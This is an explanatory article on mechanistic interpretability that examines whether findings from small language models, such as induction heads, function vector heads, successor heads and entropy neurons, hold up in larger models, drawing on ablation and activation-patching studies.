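# Interpretability findings from small language models that did not hold at larger scale

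## What does it mean for a finding to hold in a larger model?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to find the parts of a trained neural network that produce a given behaviour, and to describe what those parts compute. Much of the early work on language models used very small ones: toy networks with a few layers, OpenAI's GPT-2 small with its 124 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the smaller models in the Pythia research family. Many models in everyday use are hundreds of times larger. Whether the findings carry over to larger models has to be tested, and there is no single answer because two networks can share a mechanism in one respect and differ in another.

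### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long vector of numbers for each one. Every layer adds something to that vector. Researchers call the running total the residual stream, a view that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) and their *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In the notation of Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), whose *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* surveys the field, the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$ is

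$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

where $a$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $f$ the output of its feed-forward part, usually called the MLP. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores give the probabilities for the next token. Since layers only add, something that layer 2 writes is still available to layer 9, unless a layer in between cancels it.

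Attention heads move information between positions. For the current token, a head computes weights over that token and all earlier ones, then adds a weighted mix of their contents to the current token's vector in the residual stream. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads, or 144 in total. The MLP consists of neurons and works on one position at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in that position's vector and passes it through a nonlinear function. It then adds a fixed output vector to the stream, scaled by the result.

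A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay on image-recognition networks, argues that features correspond to directions in the space of activations (the values a network computes on a particular input). A direction may coincide with a single neuron, but often it does not. One neuron in the vision network InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Neurons like this, which respond to inputs with no visible common theme, are called polysemantic. The usual explanation for them is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. This is possible because a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles. Features stored this way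 interfere with each other somewhat, but the interference does little harm as long as the overlapping features rarely occur together.

### How researchers test a claim about a component

What an attention head attends to suggests what it does, but only an intervention can show that a behaviour depends on it. The bluntest intervention is ablation, in which researchers replace a component's output with zero, or with its average over many texts, and check how the model's behaviour changes. Ablation removes everything the component contributes, including contributions unrelated to the behaviour being studied.

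Activation patching is more selective. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and saves its activations. She then runs it on "The Colosseum is in the city of", but overwrites the vector at one layer and one token with a saved one. Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) show such a case in *PatchLens*, a paper on a browser tool for these experiments. Copying just the layer-20 vector at "Tower" into the Colosseum run changed the model's answer from Rome to Paris.

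What a patch can detect depends on the pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that swapping in activations from an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would locate where the model stores the language, while activations from "The Louvre is in" locate the handling of the landmark. Patching cannot detect anything the two prompts have in common. The direction of the patch also matters. Restoring one activation in a run on the wrong prompt tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour, and corrupting one activation in a run on the right prompt tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give different results. If either of two heads can do a job alone, corrupting one of them changes little, so a small ablation effect is weak evidence that a head does not matter. Some models contain backup heads that become active only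 when the main head fails, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect.

A circuit is the set of model components that produce a behaviour, along with the connections between them. The standard check on a circuit is faithfulness, the share of the model's performance on the task that remains when everything outside the circuit is disabled or corrupted. If the whole model scores the right answer 3 points above the wrong one, and the circuit alone scores it 2.4 points above, the circuit's faithfulness is 80%.

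### The small models, and why researchers chose them

The simplest models that researchers study are toy transformers, with perhaps one to four layers, often trained from scratch on one task such as addition. They are appealing because a person can sometimes work out the whole algorithm from the weights. GPT-2 is a family of four real language models, from 124 million parameters (small) to 1.5 billion (XL).

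Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built the Pythia models for comparisons across size. They trained eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same data in the same order, about 300 billion tokens each. They trained every size twice, once on the full dataset and once on a version with near-duplicates removed, and published 154 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of each model, so researchers can check at what size, and when in training, something appears. For instance, they found that from about 45% of the way through training, models of 2.8 billion parameters and up became more accurate on tasks whose key terms were frequent in the training data. The smaller models largely lacked that pattern, so nobody could have discovered it by studying them alone. The suite does not isolate size perfectly. The 410-million model has 24 layers and the 1-billion model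 has only 16, so it is hard to say which layers correspond.

Researchers started with small models mainly because the experiments take less compute. A plain patching sweep needs a separate run for every component it tests. Pythia-12B has 1,440 heads, ten times as many as GPT-2 small, so there are roughly a hundred times as many pairs of heads whose connection one might test, and each run also takes more compute. Approximations can score all the connections at once, with some loss of accuracy. Small models need so little compute that Trott (2025) ran nine versions of each of four small Pythia models on a laptop for *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*.

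As a result, the literature is skewed toward small models. Of seven circuits that Rai and colleagues list as examples, six come from toy models, GPT-2 small or Pythia-70M, and only one, for arithmetic, comes from a model with billions of parameters. Selection contributes to this skew as well as cost. A circuit study makes sense only for a behaviour that the model performs reliably, so the behaviours with known circuits tend to be ones that even a very weak model can manage.

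Developers of the leading commercial models of 2026 mostly do not publish parameter counts, so there is no exact figure for how much larger those models are than GPT-2 or Pythia. Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta that Lincroft and colleagues use as an example, has about 560 times the parameters of GPT-2 small and about six times those of the largest Pythia. It also differs from both families in other ways, such as its training data.

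### The universality hypothesis

Researchers still had a reason to expect findings to transfer. The universality hypothesis, the third of three claims in *Zoom In*, is that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." If it holds, a mechanism found in GPT-2 small is a finding about language models in general. Olah and colleagues imagined a "periodic table" of features that researchers could look for in any new network. If the hypothesis is mostly false, researchers would have to pick a few models of particular importance to society and study each from scratch, hoping, as the essay puts it, that they "stop changing every year".

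Olah and colleagues called the evidence at the time "anecdotal." Detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, had turned up in several vision networks with different architectures, and in networks trained on a different set of images. The comparison included no language models and did not test the effect of size. Two networks of similar capacity might converge on the same solution because it is the best one their capacity allows. A network with a hundred times the capacity can represent other solutions, so convergence between networks of similar capacity does not settle whether a much larger one would learn the same solution.

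Universality does not always hold between models of similar size either. Rai and colleagues describe the evidence for circuits as mixed. Some kinds of attention head recur across many language models, but two networks trained on the same modular addition task (addition that wraps around, as on a clock face) from different random starting points can learn qualitatively different circuits. So when a larger model lacks a circuit found in a smaller one, part of the difference may be variation that would also appear between two small models.

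Some early work distinguished the results it expected to generalise from those it was less sure about. *Zoom In* found superposition in a real vision network, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) reproduced it in tiny artificial ones. *Toy Models* expected superposition and polysemantic neurons to be common in real models, but called its results on the geometry of the features and on how they form during training "much more uncertain".

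### Four levels of transfer

A finding holds in a larger model if it passes the same test there that established it in the small one. But most findings make several claims, each with its own test. These claims cover what kind of component is involved, where it is in the network, what algorithm it is part of, and how much it matters to the model's behaviour.

Suppose a researcher finds a "bracket head" in layer 5 of GPT-2 small. Wherever a bracket might close, the head attends to the most recent open bracket and raises the probability of the matching closing bracket. Removing the head lowers the model's accuracy at closing brackets from 90% to 40%. She reports that GPT-2 small closes brackets with a bracket head.

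A second team now examines a model with 36 layers of 40 heads. They find three heads that attend to open brackets and promote the right partner, so the kind of component has transferred. All three are near layer 27, three quarters of the way through the model, whereas the original was less than halfway through, so the location has not transferred in either absolute or relative depth. The team then traces what the heads depend on. In GPT-2 small, the head found its target without help from other components, by attending most to recent tokens that looked like open brackets. In the larger model, the three heads depend on MLP neurons in earlier layers that track how deeply the brackets are nested, so the same kind of head is part of a different algorithm. When the team ablates all three heads, accuracy falls from 99% to 96%. Further ablations are needed to tell whether the heads matter much less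 than their counterpart did or whether backup components compensate for their loss.

The original finding holds in the larger model if it means that large models have bracket heads, but it is close to false if it means that large models use those heads to close brackets. Both are natural paraphrases of what the first researcher reported, and much of the disagreement about whether interpretability results scale comes from switching between two such claims. A finding passes most easily at the level of whether the larger model has the same kind of component. Passing at this level gets easier with size, because a loose definition will pick out more heads by chance among 1,440 than among 144.

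Trott's paper offers a more systematic scheme, with five "axes of correspondence" along which two models might share a mechanism. The scheme is meant for any two models, including models of the same size trained from different random initializations, so its axes only partly match the four levels.

| Trott's axis | What the two models must share | Nearest level of transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Components that meet the same functional definition, wherever they are | Kind of component |
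| Positional | The absolute layer or the relative depth | Location |
| Relational | The way the components interact with others | Algorithm, in part |
| Developmental | The point in training at which the components emerge | None |
| Configurational | The region of weight space or activation space | None |

Trott treats function as the minimal standard for calling two circuits the same, and probably the only strictly necessary one. Agreement on the other axes adds confidence. He rules out comparing heads by their number within a layer, because that number is arbitrary. There is no reason to expect head 3 of layer 5 to do the same job in another model, even one with identical architecture and data. In practice, models can agree more on one axis than on another. In small Pythia models, heads that attend to the previous token formed at consistent times in training but in less consistent places.

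The paper has no separate axis for importance. A component passes on function if it meets the definition, so the three bracket heads would pass. Trott's plainer account of the same ideas, *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, gives an example of shared function in which knocking out each circuit changes each model's behaviour in a similar way. The bracket heads fail by that standard, since removing them lowered the small model's accuracy by 50 points and the large model's by only 3. This stricter standard is the useful one for anyone who wants to explain or control a large model.

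### Three ways for a finding to fail

"It did not hold at scale" can mean different things. Suppose the finding is that certain attention heads contribute to a behaviour in a small model. The claim may be false of the larger model: researchers repeat the original test and find no such heads, or find that the larger model uses another algorithm for the behaviour. The claim may also still be true but explain less, because the heads exist and do what they did before, but most of the behaviour now comes from other parts of the model.

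In the third situation, the claim was already too strong for the small model, which is easy to mistake for an effect of size. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that patching results hold only for the kind of prompts in the experiment. If the first researcher tested her bracket head on short sentences with one pair of brackets, she learned nothing about nested ones, and the head might fail on those in GPT-2 small too. Rai and colleagues report that methods for finding circuits generalise poorly to adversarial examples, which are inputs chosen to make the circuit fail. Anyone who then tests a larger model on harder prompts, finds that the mechanism does not account for its behaviour and blames scale has changed both the model and the prompts. This is easy to fix by running the new test on the small model as well.

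## Do induction heads exist in larger models, and do they do the same job there?

An induction head continues a pattern that has already occurred in the text. If "Mrs Dursley" appears once and the text later reaches "Mrs" again, the head raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues found such heads in 2021, in toy transformers with two layers and no MLPs. A year later, several of the same researchers proposed that induction heads account for most of the in-context learning in large models. In-context learning is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without changing its parameters. Researchers have since found induction heads in much larger models, but the proposal about their importance has held up less well. This is partly because of how people measured in-context learning, an issue unrelated to model size.

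### How two heads complete a pattern

Consider a text of the form [A][B] … [A], where A and B stand for any two tokens. The model has to predict what follows the second A. Two attention heads in different layers handle this together:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information from each token to the one after it. At B, it adds a note to the residual stream that amounts to "I follow A".
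2. At the second A, an induction head in a later layer compares the current token with the notes at all earlier positions. The note at B matches, so most of the head's attention goes to B.
3. The induction head copies the identity of B to the current position, which raises B's score as the next token.

The second head depends on information that an earlier layer has written, so a standard transformer with one layer cannot have induction heads. The rule works for any A and B, including strings of tokens that never occurred in the training data, which a memorised table of common word pairs could not handle.

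Even small models do not all use this algorithm. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, report evidence of a second one in GPT-2. In this version, the earlier head attends from the second A back to the first A and copies the first A's position. The induction head then attends to the next position, where B is. This works only in models that add position information to the residual stream, which some architectures don't do.

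Researchers therefore usually identify induction heads by behaviour. The standard test text is a string of random tokens followed by the same string again. Knowledge of language is no help with random tokens, so a model can only predict the second half by copying. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, use 50 random tokens $r_1 \dots r_{50}$ and their repetition $r'_1 \dots r'_{50}$, and define the induction score of a head $a$ as

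$$S_I(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} w_a(r'_i,\, r_{i+1})$$

where $w_a(x, y)$ stands for how strongly the head attends from token $x$ back to token $y$. In words, the score adds up the attention that goes from each repeated token to whatever followed that token the first time. Yin and Steinhardt average over 1,000 random strings and divide by the head's total attention, so scores fall between 0 and 1.

This score, which other papers call the prefix-matching score, measures only the attention in step 2. Olsson and colleagues' definition also requires the copying in step 3. The difference matters more in larger models, because in those with more than 16 layers they found a few heads that attend to the right token but then lower its probability. A count based on attention alone would include these heads.

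### Induction heads in models of up to 20 billion parameters

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers. Some were toy models of one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and one series ran from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. Induction heads formed in all the standard models with more than one layer. Yin and Steinhardt computed induction scores for the heads of 12 models from other developers: seven Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the four GPT-2 models, and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The scores changed little with model size. The highest score in each model rose slightly with size, while the average over the top 2% of heads fell slightly.

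Newer models also have these heads. Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, examined Llama-3-8B and the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2-20B. In Llama-3-8B, about 3% of the 1,024 heads score 0.3 or more, and some reach 0.98. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) maps induction scores in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. The existence of induction heads therefore carries over to these models, but their location does so only loosely. Most induction heads in Yin and Steinhardt's models are in early to middle layers, while Crosbie and Shutova found high-scoring heads spread across layers.

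The algorithm is harder to check. Researchers could read the two-head circuit from the weights of toy models without MLPs, but Olsson and colleagues could not do this for models with MLPs. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, found some indirect evidence in a billion-parameter model. They patched the output of a layer containing previous-token heads from a partly trained model into a copy with random weights. The highest induction score in the untrained copy rose from 0.076 to 0.122. The effect is small, but the later heads were untrained, so the patched output (presumably its information about previous tokens) must have caused it.

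In a preliminary experiment, the same group also trained a model with a penalty on the attention pattern that the induction score measures. The scores fell, but the model still learned to repeat random strings by reading the information from a neighbouring position. So a low induction score does not prove that a model cannot copy.

### The original case for a larger role

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss (its prediction error) is on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. Later researchers call this the token-loss difference. A model that makes good use of the preceding text should predict late tokens better than early ones.

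They gave six arguments that induction heads cause most of this improvement. One is that the heads appear in the same short window early in training when the token-loss difference jumps. For another, they changed the heads in some models so that each position could directly mix in information from the previous token, which makes a single layer enough for induction. With this change, one-layer models acquired the improvement, which they otherwise lack, and two-layer models acquired it earlier in training.

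The most direct evidence came from ablation. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the token-loss difference. Removing them also had a clear effect in small models with MLPs, but that result was harder to interpret because the MLPs may be part of the same computation. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for the series of models that went up to 13 billion parameters.

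"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" relies partly on examples for its evidence about large models. It describes heads in a 13-billion-parameter model that copy random strings, as induction heads do, but also do something more abstract. One of them attends to the right word when the same sentence appears in English, French and German, even though the word order differs. Another handles lines such as "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. When the model has to predict the number, about 65% of this head's attention goes to earlier lines of the correct type. In literal copying, an induction head finds an earlier A that was followed by B, and predicts B when A appears again. These examples suggest a looser rule, in which the head finds something similar to A and predicts something similar to B.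 If large models have many heads like this, induction could explain much more than literal repetition, but a few hand-picked heads are weak evidence of how much of a model's in-context learning works this way.

The paper is open about the limits of all this. It includes a table that rates the best evidence for each version of the claim, and the ratings get weaker from left to right:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
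|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute some of the in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They contribute most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The last of the six arguments extrapolates from small models. All the measurements look similar in small and large models, so the simplest guess is that the mechanism is the same. Olsson and colleagues also gave the best reason to doubt this. An induction head builds on the output of an earlier head, and larger models have more heads and so more room for other combinations of this kind, which might form at the same time. Above some size, those other heads could together contribute more than induction heads do.

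Their data also suggested that the token-loss difference was unlikely to track few-shot accuracy, which is how often a model gives the right answer after seeing worked examples in its prompt. Few-shot accuracy is known to improve with model size, but after the early jump, the token-loss difference is roughly the same, about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss), in every model from two layers to 13 billion parameters. Large models do predict better, but they gain most of that advantage within the first ten tokens. Olsson and colleagues knew that "in-context learning" could refer to either measure and chose the loss-based one because it is more general.

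### Function vector heads

By 2025, function vector heads were a rival candidate to induction heads for explaining few-shot learning. These attention heads produce an output that encodes the task itself. For the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", where the model should answer "late", the task is "give the opposite". If researchers average this output over many such prompts and add it to the model's activations on a prompt with no useful examples, the model will often do the task anyway. The averaged output is called a function vector.

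Yin and Steinhardt compared the two kinds of head in their 12 models. To find the function vector heads, they used a form of activation patching that Todd and colleagues had developed. For each head $a$ and task $t$:

1. They ran the model on correct prompts for the task and averaged the head's output, which gives $\bar{a}^t$.
2. They shuffled the answers among the worked examples. The resulting prompt $\tilde{p}$ no longer shows what the task is.
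3. They ran the model on $\tilde{p}$ with and without replacing the head's output by $\bar{a}^t$, and recorded how much the replacement raised the model's output for the correct answer $y$.

The function vector score is that increase:

$$S_{FV}(a \mid \tilde{p}) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

They computed these scores on 26 tasks and tested ablation on 19 others, with 100 prompts per task and ten worked examples per prompt. For each kind, they took the top 2% of heads as the representative set, about 20 heads in Pythia-6.9B.

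The sets of induction heads and function vector heads hardly overlap. In seven of the models they have no heads in common, and in the other five the overlap is between 5% and 15%. But the scores are correlated. A typical function vector head has a higher induction score than 90 to 95% of the heads in its model, and in most models the same is true of a typical induction head's function vector score. Part of the connection comes from training. In the Pythia models, induction heads appear at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function vector heads start with high induction scores that later decline, but Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed from a function vector head into an induction head. They speculate that induction is a simpler mechanism that helps models learn the more complex function vector mechanism.

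Because of this correlation, removing the heads with the highest induction scores also removes some heads that are good at encoding tasks, so researchers cannot tell which removal hurt performance. Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran their ablations in two ways. First they ranked heads by one score and removed the top 1 to 20%, replacing each head's output with its average. Then they repeated this but left the top 2% of function vector heads in place when removing induction heads, and vice versa.

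Removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, and removing function vector heads lowered it further still. But most of the effect of removing induction heads disappeared when the top function vector heads were kept. In models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads this way lowered accuracy about as much as removing the same number of random heads. Removing function vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The two kinds of heads had similar effects in the 70-million-parameter model, but the gap between them widened with model size.

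The result for the 70-million-parameter model is less reliable than it looks, because the model has only 48 heads, so its top 2% is a single head. Its function vector scores are also so low that Yin and Steinhardt wonder whether the model is too small to have such heads at all. The trend across the other models doesn't depend on this result. Oddly, function vector scores themselves show no clear trend with size, and Llama 2 scores low, so whatever makes these heads more important in larger models does not show up as a higher score per head.

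### Why the earlier studies disagreed

Yin and Steinhardt think the choice of measure explains most of the disagreement. When they repeated the exclusion ablations with the token-loss difference in place of few-shot accuracy, the ranking of the two kinds of head reversed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function vector heads did. So Olsson and colleagues were probably right about the quantity they measured, and readers who equated it with learning a task from examples were wrong.

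Even on this measure, the gap between the two kinds of head shrinks as models grow, so the original claim may well hold less strongly in larger models. Yin and Steinhardt also found that in models below 160 million parameters, neither kind of head affected the token-loss difference much more than random heads did, whereas Olsson and colleagues saw large effects in their toy models. The two groups used different models and removed different sets of heads, and it isn't clear which difference explains the discrepancy.

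The rest comes from the reliance on small models and the correlation between the scores. The early ablations did not control for function vector heads, which researchers had not yet identified. The smaller the model, the less this omission would have mattered.

### The evidence from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B

Crosbie and Shutova measured few-shot accuracy in large models and still concluded that induction heads are essential, so the use of small models cannot be the whole explanation. They removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest induction scores and compared this with removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

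One of their tasks asks whether four letters repeat in an alternating pattern. The prompt labels strings such as "X H X H" as "Foo" and strings with no pattern as "Bar", and the model has to label a new string. These are the accuracies with ten worked examples, where guessing gives 50%:

| Heads removed | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Top 1% by induction score | 59.7% | 73.4% |
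| Random 1% | 85.9% | 86.9% |
| Top 3% by induction score | 51.5% | 72.5% |
| Random 3% | 79.7% | 84.1% |

Removing about ten induction heads, out of 1,024 attention heads in total, lowers Llama-3-8B's accuracy most of the way to chance. The effect is smaller in InternLM2-20B. This is consistent with induction heads mattering less in larger models, but two models from different developers are weak evidence of a trend.

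Ordinary language tasks gave similar results. Crosbie and Shutova measured how much a model gains from ten examples compared with none, and how much of that gain remains after ablation. In Llama-3-8B, removing the top 1% of induction heads cut the gain by 64% when the task was judging whether a sentence is subjective, while removing random heads cut it by 12%. On movie-review sentiment, removing the induction heads eliminated the gain.

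Crosbie and Shutova had no control for function vector heads, and Yin and Steinhardt suggest that some of the heads they removed served as both induction and function vector heads. That is plausible, since Yin and Steinhardt saw the same kind of drop before they excluded function vector heads. However, Crosbie and Shutova also ran a second experiment on the letter and word tasks, in which they left the heads in place and blocked only the attention that induction would require, from each token to the tokens that had followed similar ones. In Llama-3-8B, blocking this attention in the top 1% of heads lowered accuracy on the letter task to 65.3%, nearly as low as removing the heads did. In InternLM2-20B, blocking did more damage than removal. The heads' induction-like attention therefore matters for these tasks, whatever else the heads do.

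This can also be explained another way, though less convincingly. On the letter tasks, the blocked attention went to labels, line breaks and colons. A function vector head presumably also has to read the labels to identify the task, so the block could have disabled both mechanisms.

The choice of tasks probably explains more. In Crosbie and Shutova's experiments, the answer is one of a few labels, usually two, that the prompt has already shown several times. A head can solve such a task well by finding a similar earlier example and copying its label. Yin and Steinhardt took most of their tasks from a collection that includes many, such as naming the capital of a country that isn't among the examples, where copying cannot help because the answer is not in the prompt.

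### Training a model not to copy

Şahin and colleagues tested this distinction by changing how models are trained. They call a task extractive if the answer is in the prompt and abstractive if the model has to produce something new. If in-context learning depends on induction heads, or develops from them during training, a model that never learns to copy well should be bad at both kinds of task.

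Their method, HAPAX, is named after the linguists' term for a word that occurs only once in a text. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model with the Pythia settings on 41.7 billion tokens, but left a token out of the loss if it and the token before it had already occurred as a pair in the same context, since the model could have predicted it by copying. This excluded 31.7% of the tokens from the loss. They also trained a second model on the same text in the ordinary way.

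By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy at repeating random strings was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. Only one of its 128 heads ever reached an induction score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Training on fewer tokens did not cause the drop. When Şahin and colleagues instead left the same number of tokens out of the training loss at random positions, the model repeated strings correctly 93.5% of the time after 5,000 steps, compared with 93.7% for ordinary training and 13.3% for HAPAX.

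Abstractive ability survived in the HAPAX model, which averaged 19.5% over 34 tasks, compared with 20.6% for the ordinary model. At 2.8 billion parameters, the HAPAX model was slightly ahead, with 25.2% against 23.0%. The HAPAX model did worse on nearly all the extractive tasks, and its token-loss difference got worse during training. When Şahin and colleagues recomputed that measure on tokens that copying cannot predict, the two models with one billion parameters were statistically indistinguishable. This supports Yin and Steinhardt's view that the token-loss difference mostly reflects copying.

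Some of the HAPAX results need careful interpretation. In a stricter test, where no worked example had the same answer as the question, the HAPAX model scored 22.1% and the ordinary model 15.1% at 1 billion parameters. But HAPAX training also seems to have taught the model to avoid repetition. That gives it an unfair advantage when a task has only two labels, because every example in the strict test then shows the wrong one. On sentiment, the 2.8-billion-parameter HAPAX model scored 28.8% in the standard test and 86.7% in the strict one, which looks a lot like this effect. The ordinary model fell from 61.9% to 20.6%, so it was relying heavily on the labels in the prompt.

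The comparison is fairer on tasks where the answer never appears among the examples in either test, and the HAPAX model does well on those. At 2.8 billion parameters, it named the right capital 61.4% of the time, against 48.7% for the ordinary model, and was also better at translating words from French and Spanish. Function vector heads still formed in the HAPAX models and mattered for abstractive tasks.

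This is good evidence that few-shot learning does not need strong induction heads, and it counts against the idea that models must go through a stage of strong induction before they develop few-shot learning. However, both model sizes are small by current standards, and HAPAX weakened copying without eliminating it, so a modest amount of induction might still be necessary.

### How much depends on size

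The pattern that Yin and Steinhardt found has held in newer models. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) trained three 36-layer models on the same 100 billion tokens and repeated the exclusion ablations on them. One was a standard transformer with 3 billion parameters. Another started with four layers and grew by duplicating blocks of layers during training, and the third ran one block of layers twice in each pass, which takes fewer parameters. In all three, removing function vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, and the reverse was true for the token-loss difference.

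But the models differed in how much they relied on induction heads. When Kapl and colleagues removed larger shares of these heads, both measures fell further in the grown and looped models than in the standard one. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four-layer network. The grown and standard models end up the same size, so how a model acquires its layers also affects how much it relies on induction heads.

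Small models also differ in how much copying depends on their best induction head. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports top induction scores of at least 0.87 in eight small open models, where a random head would score about 0.01. Removing the best induction head clearly reduced performance on a copying test in OPT-125M and Pythia-160M, but had weak or insignificant effects in the GPT-2 models. Removing the MLP in the same layer did at least as much damage as removing the head. A researcher who tested only GPT-2 models might have concluded that the best induction head was unnecessary even for copying.

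Compensation between heads could account for some of this variation. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces induction heads back to the training examples that promote them, compares shifts in the induction scores of all heads in two Pythia models. The shifts were small and mostly in the same direction in the 14-million-parameter model, while in the 160-million-parameter model some heads became much weaker and others became stronger. If larger models compensate more, ablation will understate the role of their heads, as it does with backup heads. But compensation would not explain why removing function vector heads does more damage as models grow, unless models compensate much better for losing induction heads than for losing function vector heads.

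On balance, induction heads do exist in larger models, and their basic mechanism of matching and copying also transfers, as far as anyone has been able to test it. They still do the important job of copying from the context, including labels in a few-shot prompt. The claim that they are the main mechanism of in-context learning does not transfer, at least if in-context learning means learning a new task from examples. Size is part of the reason, since the gap between the two kinds of head widens from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, but the change of measure probably matters more. Nobody in this debate has yet published the exclusion test on a model above 7 billion parameters, and Crosbie and Shutova's results for InternLM2-20B make that the obvious next experiment.

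## Which other components found in small models turn up again in larger ones?

Induction heads are the best-studied component that recurs across model sizes. Researchers have also found attention heads that continue sequences such as the days of the week, and neurons that lower a model's confidence, in models from well under a billion parameters to 7 billion or more. An account of how models recall facts held in both a model with 1.5 billion parameters and one four times as large, although a popular inference from it was wrong in both. Another mechanism, which tracks who goes with what in a prompt, appeared only in the larger models.

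### Successor heads

When a successor head attends to "Monday", it raises the score of "Tuesday", and when it attends to "3", it raises the score of "4". Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, look for such heads directly in the weights, without running the model on any text. For a token $t$, they compute

$$W_U \, W_{OV} \, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E \, t)$$

From right to left, $W_E$ turns the token into a vector and the model's first MLP processes it. The head applies the matrix $W_{OV}$ to whatever it attends to, and the output matrix $W_U$ produces the token scores. The head passes the test for "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher score than any other day. The test covers eight kinds of sequence, including the numbers up to 200, months and letters. A head counts as a successor head if it passes for more than half of all the tokens.

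This test is hard to pass by chance because a number has up to 199 competitors, so larger models are unlikely to pass it just because they have more heads. In Pythia-1.4B, the best head scores eight times as high as the second best.

Gould and colleagues found successor heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 models, from 31 million to 12 billion parameters. GPT-2 large has none by their standard, although GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL both do. Size can't explain why GPT-2 large lacks them when a smaller and a larger model have them, so this looks like the kind of variation that also occurs between models of similar size.

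To find out what information the heads use from their input, they also trained a sparse autoencoder on the output of the first MLP in Pythia-1.4B. A sparse autoencoder is a network that represents activations using a few features from a large learned dictionary. For each number, they looked for the feature that mattered most for predicting the next one. Numbers with the same last digit, such as 2, 32 and 172, tended to share this feature, so there is roughly one feature per digit. These features also appear in words, such as the feature for 2 in "second", "twelve" and "February". Subtracting the feature for 5 from the vector for "fifth" and adding the feature for 7 makes the successor head output "eighth".

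This account of the features is less complete than that of the heads. The arithmetic worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% for months, and only when the new digit was higher than the old one. The features don't capture the heads' general bias towards larger numbers. They also failed to steer days and letters, which the heads can handle. Gould and colleagues show the same last-digit pattern in Pythia-2.8B and a version of GPT-2 medium, a much narrower range of sizes than they cover for the heads. They had left Roman numerals out of the original test, and on these all the Pythia models they tried did well but the first Llama-7B did not.

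The evidence that successor heads are important comes from a single model, Pythia-1.4B. In each of 64 passages with numbered lists, its successor head contributed more directly to the right answer than any other head. In ordinary text, continuing sequences accounted for only about 38% of the head's improvement to prediction, and completing acronyms accounted for some of the rest. Successor heads also appear in models with 12 billion parameters, but nobody has shown that larger models depend on them as much.

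### Neurons that regulate confidence

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explain how a group of neurons in the last layer, known as entropy neurons, can make a model less certain of its prediction without favouring any particular token. Entropy is a measure of how spread out the predicted probabilities are.

The explanation depends on a step called layer normalisation. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it rescales the last vector $x$ in the residual stream to a standard size. Leaving out some learned constants, it computes

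$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \epsilon}}$$

where $m(x)$ is the mean of the vector's entries, $\mathrm{Var}(x)$ is their variance, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose a neuron adds a large amount to $x$ in a direction that the output matrix ignores. This changes no score directly. But it increases the variance, so the normalisation divides everything else by a larger number, and all the scores shrink together. If three tokens have scores of 6, 4 and 2, the first gets a probability of 87%. If the scores shrink to 3, 2 and 1, the order stays the same but the first token's probability falls to 67%.

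In GPT-2 small, the output matrix gives almost no weight to about a dozen directions in the 768-dimensional residual stream, so they have almost no effect on the scores. The entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these directions.

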